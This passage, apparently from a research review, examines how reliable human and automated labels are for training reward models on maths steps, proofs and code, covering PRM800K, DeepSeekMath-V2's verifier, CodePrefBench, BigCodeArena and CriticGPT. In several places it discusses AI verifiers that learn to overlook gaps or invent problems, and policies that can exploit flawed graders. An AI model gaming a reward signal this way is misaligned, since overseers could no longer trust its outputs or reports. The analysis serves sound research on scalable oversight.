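Random errors partly cancel out. Suppose annotators mislabel 15% of steps at random. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will give each sound step a probability of 0.85 and each bad step 0.15. A sound ten-step solution then scores 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, while a ten-step solution with one bad step scores about 0.03, so the model still ranks the sound one higher. The noise does some harm, because a sound solution with 21 steps would score slightly below the flawed ten-step one. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the probabilities creates a slight bias against long solutions.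 Systematic errors don't cancel out. If most annotators accept the five-colours argument, a reward model will learn to score it highly, however many labels there are.

Another experiment suggests that the labels contain information that an answer key lacks. The researchers used the large reward model to classify whole solutions as right or wrong, then trained small outcome reward models on those classifications. These did noticeably better than small models trained on the answer key, even though the test counted only final answers. The researchers think this is because the large model rejected solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which an answer key would count as correct.

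The ambiguity of the neutral label mattered little for this test, changing the result by at most 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Counting neutral steps as correct gave the 78.2%, and counting them as incorrect gave 77.4%. When the researchers scored each solution by its weakest step instead of multiplying the step scores, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. The effect may be small because harmless steps, such as restating the question, appear in both good and bad solutions and so don't affect which one is chosen. Later users have mostly counted neutral steps as correct. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), for example, treats them as free of errors but not optimal.

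### Several experts on each solution

PRM800K has no published agreement rate. ProcessBench is valuable here because it draws partly on the same MATH problems, and Zheng and colleagues published detailed agreement figures for it. Even annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions, which OpenAI had deliberately withheld from PRM800K's annotators.

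The first two columns of figures show how often the first three experts all agreed on the solutions the researchers kept. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are collections of olympiad-level problems.

| Problems | Agreement on flawed solutions | Agreement on sound solutions | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
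| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls steadily down both of the first two columns. Comparing the columns with each other is a little unfair, because experts who agree that a solution is flawed must also pick the same step, often out of eight or nine. Each expert found the agreed step in about 76% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, by the same rough calculation that gave 87% for grade-school problems. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers discarded the solutions on which the experts disagreed most.

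Zheng and colleagues also discarded the under 1% of solutions that the experts had judged correct even though the final answer didn't match the key. In these cases, either the key was wrong or at least three experts had missed the same error with a reference solution in front of them. Their rarity is reassuring, but the check can't detect shared mistakes about solutions with right answers, and on hard problems those solutions often contain flawed steps (last column).

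More recent projects have also found that people agree much better on whether a solution contains an error than on where it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a pilot on 18 pieces of model reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact step. Counting choices one step apart as agreement raised the last figure to 64%. The sample is tiny, but the low agreement on the exact step matters because step labels depend on it.

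Some of this disagreement is about definitions. In ProcessBench, a missing justification is an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead marks the first step that isn't justified, even if it is true. The paper suggests that this may be why its model often flags an earlier step than ProcessBench does, but doesn't test this directly. PRM800K has yet another rule, for computations that are easy to verify, and a reward model that learned it perfectly might score lower on ProcessBench for applying it.

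### Human labels against automatic ones

Because human step labels are expensive, researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to have a language model judge each step. Another is sampling, in which a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. Sampling needs only an answer key, but it measures whether the model can still reach the answer from that step. A strong model may fix an earlier mistake, so that a wrong step is counted as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct for this.

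Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of the Qwen team at Alibaba, compared all three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained one reward model on each kind and tested each model on best-of-8 selection, judged by final answers and averaged over seven sets of problems, and on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
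|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Of the three reward models, the one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, and the worst at selecting answers. The differences in selection were small, and a simple majority vote beat all three models with 66.2%. The reversal makes sense because best-of-8 gives full credit to a right answer with bad reasoning, so a reward model can lose points for correctly marking such solutions down. Someone who looked only at the selection scores might conclude that human labels were the worst of the three.

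The reward model trained on human labels was the best of those compared at finding errors, but on Omni-MATH it correctly located the first error in only about 30% of flawed solutions. The comparison also doesn't isolate label quality, because PRM800K differs from the other datasets in its problems and in the model that wrote the solutions. ProcessBench itself consists of human judgements, so a type of error that both groups of annotators missed would not lower the score.

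The Qwen researchers then combined the automatic methods, keeping a solution only when sampling and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. The two methods agreed on only about 40% of solutions. The final reward model, trained on data filtered this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on PRM800K. By early 2025, developers who discarded much of their automatically labeled data could get better results than with PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels, at least on these problems.

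The advantage shrinks on harder problems. The larger Qwen reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, which uses stronger models' solutions to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad problems. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. Reliable human labels for such problems take a long time to produce. Hard2Verify required over 500 hours to annotate and review 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each. Annotators could consult official solutions, and three rounds of review followed the first annotation.

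Agreement between runs of a model judge doesn't guarantee correctness either. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human annotators found substantive errors in 7.5% of the items that a model had marked "no error" in all eight of its checks. Formal proof checkers can also reject sound steps. *LeanPRM* translates steps into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and in one case it labelled a sound step as wrong because the translation had misnamed a theorem in Lean's library.

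### Whose agreement PRO-Step measured

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports how well two language models agreed when labelling steps from a system that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. QwQ-32B, an open model from Qwen, had labelled the training data, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample of 500 steps under the same instructions. Their kappa was 0.82 for answer steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Both annotators were models and the task wasn't mathematics, so the gap doesn't show that people can grade answers but not mathematical reasoning.

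The 0.12 comes from 50 reasoning steps, on which the models agreed 56% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. With so few steps, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. The instructions probably contributed to the low agreement, because they told the models to label a step "bad" by default and whenever it added no new information, even if it was true. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how subjective it is to decide what counts as new and useful. OpenAI's annotators could have labeled many true but uninformative steps neutral, but PRO-Step had no middle option.

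In a separate human check, the researchers labelled 50 of the system's attempts themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. They give no kappa and no breakdown by type of step. Attempts in the training data average 3.5 steps, and only 0.5% of those steps are pure reasoning, so a random sample of 50 attempts would contain about one pure reasoning step.

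## Mathematical proofs: expert graders and trained verifiers

PRM800K's annotators knew the correct final answer before they looked for the wrong step. Proof graders have no such answer to check, because the problem already states the conclusion and good and bad attempts both end with it. They also can rarely rely on an admission of failure. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect proofs by AI models and found only 114 that included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. The grader therefore has to read the argument and decide whether it holds.

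### Right or wrong

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. The 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, and they marked 43% correct.

Judges could pass a proof with small flaws, such as an easily fixed computational slip, if it would have earned at least five of seven points at an olympiad. But they had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious. The models had been told not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that the model couldn't derive the step.

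Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If 43% of these proofs passed too, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80. This kappa isn't directly comparable with the 0.34 for DeepMind's annotators, because they approved nearly everything.

Assuming the judges made mistakes independently, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. They found that most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions couldn't have prevented them. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports the same pattern among teaching assistants who graded students' proofs.

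Overlooking an error can lead a grader to accept a flawed proof, but not to reject a correct one. If all the mistakes were of this kind, the 5% would fall within the 43% of proofs that passed, and about 12% of the "correct" labels would be false. The 12% figure is more relevant than the 5% for a system that learns from these labels what a good proof looks like.

The true rate could be higher, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see. After the first few hundred proofs, judges also saw a list of possible issues written by OpenAI's o4-mini model. They said the list helped them find errors, and they didn't agree with o4-mini's verdicts significantly more often than before. But if two judges relied on the same list, they may have missed the same errors.

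The labels were still good enough to train on. Dekoninck and colleagues used 1,733 of them to train a small model to judge proofs, and its accuracy on 292 other proofs rose from 71% to 84%. The training data included almost no undergraduate problems, and on those its accuracy rose only from 72% to 75%. GPT-5 matched the human labels 89% of the time, about as often as a second judge did. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match only 95% of them, so this test can't show whether a model has become much better than the people who graded the proofs.

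In one of the paper's experiments, o4-mini chose correct proofs more often when it compared them than when it scored them. It wrote eight proofs of each problem and then chose the best. A random choice would have been correct 26% of the time. The model's choice was correct 36% of the time when it judged each proof separately and 47% when it compared proofs in pairs. The experiment didn't test whether people also judge proofs better in pairs.

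### Partial credit

Olympiad graders usually give marks from 0 to 7. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that they award partial credit sparingly and that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues used this scale for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competitions. Four experts with olympiad backgrounds graded 264 attempts by 11 models at the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with two grading each problem. The first problem is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n exceeds d when n is odd and large enough. The marking scheme gives one point for a formula for the digits, three for rewriting it in a more useful form, two for a bound and one for finishing the argument.

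The paper averages the two experts' marks but doesn't report how often they agreed. The marks probably agreed often, because most attempts were very poor. Seven of the models averaged under 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs got full marks. A frequent fault was calling a crucial step trivial.

Two later studies measured agreement on partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the same six problems. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI answers to research-level questions, and others then regraded some of them.

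| | Scale | Graded more than once | Same mark | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | About 500 proofs | 90.4% | n/a | About 0.80 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0–7 | 48 proofs | 58% | 85% | 0.76 (weighted) |
| *IMProofBench* | 0–3 | 18 questions, 144 comparisons | 56.2% | 89.6% | 0.40 |

Ospanov and colleagues describe their result as strong consensus, and the weighted kappa supports this. But the experts still gave different marks to 42% of the proofs, even though the researchers had designed each error to lose particular points in the marking scheme, which should make agreement easier than on naturally occurring errors.

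Much of the disagreement is about how many marks to deduct for a flaw. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level graph theory, reports that pairs of experts had kappas between 0.48 and 0.77 and interpreted the boundaries of partial credit differently. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the experts resolved such differences by discussion and found marks from 1 to 6 the most ambiguous.

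The ranking of two imperfect proofs depends on their partial marks. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), IMO medallists checked an automated judge's marks on 50 proofs. They agreed with it on whether the problem was solved (a mark of 5 or more) in 48 cases, but gave the same mark in only 30. If each proof that the judge marked 5 is paired with each one it marked 6, the medallists' marks confirm the judge's order in half of the pairs, are tied in 39% and reverse the order in 11%. A preference label based on a one-point difference therefore carries little information.

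### Referees for research proofs

On research problems, graders may also lack the necessary knowledge. In *IMProofBench*, the second person to grade an answer sometimes marked it wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited exists and applies. The original grader had usually written the question and knew the literature better. Two generalists could agree that such a proof is wrong even though it is correct.

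First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, recruited 30 expert referees to grade 39 AI proofs of ten unpublished results (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees graded each proof, and they could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If they were unsure whether a gap was minor, they had to consider whether they would trust a competent mathematician's fix without checking it.

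Even so, the referees often disagreed. To build a test for automated graders, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped the proofs from one error-prone system and kept only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of about 30 proofs.

The minor revisions category also mixes different faults. Some proofs needed a mathematical repair, while others were correct but did not credit the work they borrowed from. Three proofs of one result closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, and one of them reused the paper's terminology and labels without citing it.

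The referees found that AI proofs tended to cover routine parts in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps. One proof in probability relied on a lemma attributed to the literature. The lemma didn't appear in the cited sources, and referees constructed a counterexample showing that it was false. All three referees rejected the proof, but a grader who trusted the citation could easily have passed it.

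### How DeepSeek turned expert scores into a verifier

Expert grading is far too slow for reinforcement learning, where the policy writes huge numbers of proofs. Grading for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, took 48 experts more than 1,000 hours. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead used expert scores to train a verifier, a reward model that writes a critique of a proof before scoring it.

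They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and repeatedly revise them. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or severe omission got 0. A proof that relied on a result from a research paper couldn't get 1 unless it also proved that result, so an answer that an *IMProofBench* grader would accept could get only 0.5 here.

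The verifier reads the problem and the proof, lists any issues and gives a score. If its output is in the right format, its reward is

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

It earns 1 for matching the expert, 0.5 for being half a point off and 0 for giving the opposite verdict.

This reward trains the verifier to give the score a typical expert would give. Suppose 60% of experts would overlook a gap and score the proof 1, and the other 40% would notice it and give 0. The verifier's average reward is then 0.6 if it answers 1, 0.5 if it answers 0.5, and 0.4 if it answers 0, so training favours overlooking the gap.

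The reward also doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons for its score. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its fourth step divides by zero. A verifier that gives the same proof 0 because it objects to the second step, which is sound, still gets full reward. Shao and colleagues worried that the verifier would learn to invent problems, so they had experts rate its critiques and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier's scores remained as accurate as before, and the average rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself supplied these ratings.

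The meta-verifier checks only the verifier's criticisms. Its instructions are to accept a critique that finds no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The verifier is penalized for missing an error only through the comparison with the expert's score, so it isn't penalized if the expert missed the error too.

The researchers then trained a policy to write proofs that the verifier scores highly and to assess its own work. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the verifier scores a proof 0, the policy can still earn 0.24 by accurately describing the proof's flaws, but it gets nothing if it describes the proof as perfect.

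### How automated labels replaced the experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier needed new labels to keep up. At first, experts supplied them with the help of several critiques from the verifier. The researchers noticed that it is easier to check an objection than to find one, and automated the process:

1. The verifier critiques the proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every critique that reports a problem several times, and the critique counts as valid if most assessments confirm it.
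3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no critique finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

Repeated critiques work well for errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 10% chance of detecting an error each time, 64 independent critiques will all miss it only about once in a thousand cases. But if the experts' scores never trained it to detect a kind of error, all 64 will miss it. The flawed proof then gets a score of 1 and becomes training data for the next verifier.

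Shao and colleagues state that the automated labels aligned well with expert judgements, but give no figure. They also don't report how many experts took part, how many proofs the experts scored or how often the experts agreed.

The only other evidence about the original scores is the performance of the final system. Experts who marked its best proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The original scores are therefore very unlikely to have been mostly wrong, because a policy trained to get high scores from a verifier that accepts nonsense would not write proofs like these.

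We can't tell from the system's results whether the experts were right 95% of the time or 85%, because the researchers also started from a strong model and, for the hardest problems, generated 64 proofs and refined them for up to 16 rounds. They didn't train a second system on less accurate scores for comparison. Their comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is even weaker evidence, because they used their own verifier as the judge, and it would repeat any mistakes it had learned from the experts.

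### Letting a computer check the proof

William Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that people are usually not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs, though they are quite good at sensing weaknesses. Computers can do the formal checking. In Lean, the proof's author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

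Until recently, few AI proofs were formal. In 2025, the best specialised model that Dekoninck and colleagues considered formally proved under 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a sample.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it without journal refereeing.

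Formal checking removes the main source of error in the Open Proof Corpus, because a program doesn't overlook steps through fatigue. It can also locate a gap in a proof, which people find hard to agree on. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes its author's failed proof. A reviewer had advised the author to formalise the proof before submitting it anywhere, and after months of work with AI coding agents, the author found exactly where the gap was.

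Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem. The USAMO problem about digits is to prove that a single threshold N works for every odd n above it. Suppose the translator instead writes that for every odd n there is some N such that, if n is greater than N, the digits are large enough. This is trivially true, because we can choose N equal to n, and no number is greater than itself. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

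This is why it matters that the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis covered the statement as well as the proof. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement, but that is much easier than reading 17 million lines. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error in the main results of ten advances that OpenAI had published. But it warns that a formal proof of a related statement can't settle every published claim, and that formal proofs don't show that people have reconstructed every written argument.

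### Correctness and understanding

A proof can be correct without teaching anyone much. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives a practical reason to value understanding: readers form impressions of how an argument might extend to other settings or combine with other methods, and formal logic doesn't capture these.

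Training for correctness can make proofs harder to follow. First Proof's referees complained that one correct proof was sometimes so pedantic that they lost the train of thought, and that it proved statements no mathematician would bother to prove. DeepSeek's scoring rules would encourage this style, because they deduct half the marks for omitted details but don't penalize tedious writing.

Human rankings are better suited to judging clarity than correctness. A reader's opinion is direct evidence of whether a proof is clear to that reader, and if Lean has already confirmed two proofs, an annotator who prefers one of them can't be rewarding a hidden mistake. Mathematicians might still disagree about which proof is more illuminating. The agreement rates above don't help predict how often, since they concern correctness and credit.

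## Computer programs: developers choosing between two solutions

For most of the proofs in the last section, researchers could only compare graders with other graders. Programs are easier to check in one respect, because researchers can run two of them, see which one works, and compare the result with people's choices. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of Python programs.

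### Three developers per pair

In 1,219 of the pairs, one program is objectively better. In 660 of these, one program passes an extensive set of tests and the other fails. In 352, both programs work but one needs fewer processor instructions. In 207, one program has a vulnerability that a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) flagged, and the other is a repaired version that the analyser accepts.

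Liu and colleagues recruited 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience. Three of them judged each pair of solutions on the relevant criterion, and the majority verdict counted. If the majority didn't pick a winner, the pair scored half a point. On this measure, the developers left unsolved 15.1% of the correctness tasks, 25.1% of the efficiency tasks and 40.3% of the security tasks.

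The half points obscure whether developers were wrong or undecided. The paper reports how much of each score comes from undecided pairs, so the two can be separated:

| Criterion | Score | Majority right | No winner | Majority wrong | Judgements made with "very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 31.8% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
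| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% |

Security has the lowest score, but efficiency has by far the most wrong verdicts. When the majority picked a winner, it was right 93% of the time on correctness, 87% on security and 78% on efficiency. If a reward model's developers dropped the undecided pairs, as they often do, about 22% of the efficiency labels would be wrong. The security pairs would yield few labels, because the majority picked a winner in only about 54 of them.

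These are majority verdicts, and a single developer's label would probably be less reliable. If the three developers erred independently and their majority was right 78% of the time, each developer would be right about 70% of the time.

The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They could rate it low, high or very high, and nobody chose low. They chose very high more often for security than for efficiency, even though they saw no difference between the two solutions in most of the security pairs. This makes sense because someone who doesn't know that a function is dangerous has no reason to feel unsure about it.

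Sometimes all three developers made the same mistake. In one security pair, both programs look up a running process by an ID that the user supplies. One passes the request through the operating system's shell, so an attacker could replace the ID with a command that deletes files. The other is safe because it treats whatever the user types as plain text. All three preferred the first. In a correctness pair, the task was to count certain lower-case letters, and all three overlooked the word "lower-case".

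The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Their best scores were 68.9% on correctness, far below the developers, but 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security. Averaged over the three criteria, Llama-3.1-405B beat the developers by 82.2% to 73.2%. Without the security pairs, the developers win by 79.9% to 73.6%. The security pairs may favour models that have memorised which functions are risky, since the answer key comes from an analyser that looks for known weaknesses.

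Even the correctness score probably overstates how well the developers judge correctness. The researchers used only pairs with a clear winner. In every correctness pair, a person had written the working program and a model the broken one, whereas in RLHF a model usually writes both. The difference in style may have revealed which program worked.

The researchers also removed comments from the code by default, noting that comments written by a model can make faulty code "sound right". When they restored the comments, two preference models they had trained became less accurate at judging correctness, falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. They don't report the same test on people, though the next section describes how a confident manner can sway annotators.

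Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so the three developers judging it spent 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at about $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage, which is much less than most experienced programmers earn. At this pace, labelling 20,000 pairs would take 7,800 hours of developers' time.

### Dropping the conflicting votes

The other 145 pairs in CodePrefBench have no objective winner and record which program developers would rather use. The researchers had a model write eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks, then picked the two solutions per task whose text differed most. Three developers voted on each pair and could skip it if they considered the programs equally good. The researchers kept only the 47% of pairs without conflicting votes.

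This filter removes the pairs on which developers weigh qualities differently, so obvious choices are over-represented. Pairs can also pass the filter by luck. If every vote were a coin toss, about 77 of the 309 pairs would be unanimous. Because the developers' agreement defines the right answers, the set can't show how accurate or consistent developers are. Even without the contested pairs, the best model matched the developers only 71.7% of the time.

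### Votes from people who ran the code

Web pages and games are hard to judge by reading their code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people can ask for a program, get one from each of two anonymous models, run both and vote. In one example, two programs for a gallery website both look reasonable as text, but running them shows that one page is clearly much better. The site collected over 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had made at least two requests and run the code.

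To check the votes, two experts with more than five years of programming experience judged 470 of these sessions again. They had to run all the code and decide within ten minutes. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.61) and the other 86.0% (0.72). The experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (0.67). The site's voters, most of them unpaid members of the public, therefore agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

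All three pairs of figures imply that chance agreement was about 50%, as we would expect if voters had two options. But they had four, since they could also declare a tie or call both programs bad. Either ties were very rare in this sample or the researchers excluded them. If the researchers excluded them, agreement on all the votes would probably be lower.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to how the experts used the programs. Two programs may both run but respond differently to unusual input, so a person's verdict depends on what they try. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users of the site interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In 30 seconds, a user can see that a game doesn't start but will rarely find a bug that appears only with certain inputs.

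The BigCodeArena figures are mostly higher than CodePrefBench's, but we can't conclude that running the code made people more accurate. BigCodeArena's figures measure agreement between people, while CodePrefBench's measure accuracy against tests and other tools. The tasks also differ, since more than half of BigCodeArena's prompts are for websites or games, where running the program shows much of what a user cares about, while CodePrefBench's pairs are mostly short functions. Some of CodePrefBench's developers may also have run code, because the researchers, drawing on the developers' notes, cited manual testing as one reason the developers were more confident about correctness. To isolate the effect of running code, researchers would have to give the same pairs to two groups and let only one run the programs.

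Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with screenshots and other output. Most improved, including Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 56.7% to 62.3%, but InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The voters had seen the programs run, so seeing the same output could help a model predict their votes even if the votes were wrong.

### What developers and model judges value

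Model judges are much cheaper than developers, but they may choose for different reasons. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model judges on about 500 pairs of suggestions in each of three settings: code completion in an editor, programming questions in chat, and requested edits to existing code. A real user had already chosen one suggestion from each pair.

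Most of the judges often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the suggestions. Even when its verdict stayed the same, the best judge matched the user's choice only 68.1% of the time on completions, 67.4% in chat and 56.1% on edits. The majority verdict of human annotators matched the user's choice 83.3%, 70.0% and 66.7% of the time, but these figures come from only 30 pairs per setting, and the difference in chat amounts to less than one pair.

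To explain the choices, the researchers drew up a list of qualities, such as clarity and error handling, and had a model decide which suggestion in each pair had more of each. They then estimated how strongly each quality influenced the users and the judges. Eight qualities had significantly different weights:

- In completions, judges cared more than developers about whether the code's logic fitted the task, and less about whether the code was explicit and clear.
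- In edits, they again undervalued clarity.
- In chat, they preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones and put more weight on details specific to their problem.

One completion was part of a function that counts, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had stayed at or below that day's price. The developer chose the version that set the first day's value explicitly, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts preferred the one that left this out.

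These differences don't show that the judges were wrong. The study takes the developer's choice as its standard, so a judge that rejected a readable completion because of a hidden bug would count as misaligned if the developer had chosen it. The developers may also have chosen hastily. For completions, the researchers kept only cases in which the user took the second suggestion, because someone who takes the first may never have looked at the second.

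Model judges can learn some of what voters want. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's accuracy at predicting BigCodeArena votes from 60.4% to 66.3%, partly by having it compare the programs on one criterion at a time and partly by giving it written guidance based on how its earlier judgements had differed from the voters'.

### Helping annotators find bugs

Models can also assist human annotators. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to read a question and a program and comment on the program's faults.

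To get programs with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked critiques of the altered program, with the unusual advantage of knowing where the bug was. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

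The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Working alone, the contractors took about 50 minutes to write each critique, and they could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. They also mention that some of the bugs were difficult and that the contractors had gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

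Annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time on natural bugs, which a model had produced by accident. But an annotator had already noticed each of these bugs, so the comparison leaves out the ones that people miss.

Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their critiques were much more complete than those of unaided contractors, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

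CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did, at a rate the researchers describe as still "quite high". Contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer such comments than CriticGPT did alone, but more than unaided contractors. The researchers could make CriticGPT more cautious, but it then missed more real bugs. They didn't know which balance between false reports and missed bugs would produce the best training labels.

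Agreement between annotators depended heavily on what they were asked to judge. They agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when no known bug had been pointed out to them. Critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse, and the researchers suspect this was because inconsistent rankings had produced a worse reward model.

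CriticGPT also found problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some annotators may have been persuaded by a critique that was wrong.

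The most direct test of preference labels found no clear benefit. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. The contractors' accuracy also fell sharply as the problems got harder. (A later section discusses a related experiment with programming problems from a collection called APPS.)

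The study gives good evidence that a critic helps people write more thorough reviews, but little evidence that it helps them choose the better of two programs. The researchers didn't train a system on the assisted labels, which would have been the real test. They also warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

By late 2025, OpenAI was using automated review on its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that automated review is needed because AI systems produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at the company, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer does much better when it has access to the whole codebase instead of only the changed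 lines.

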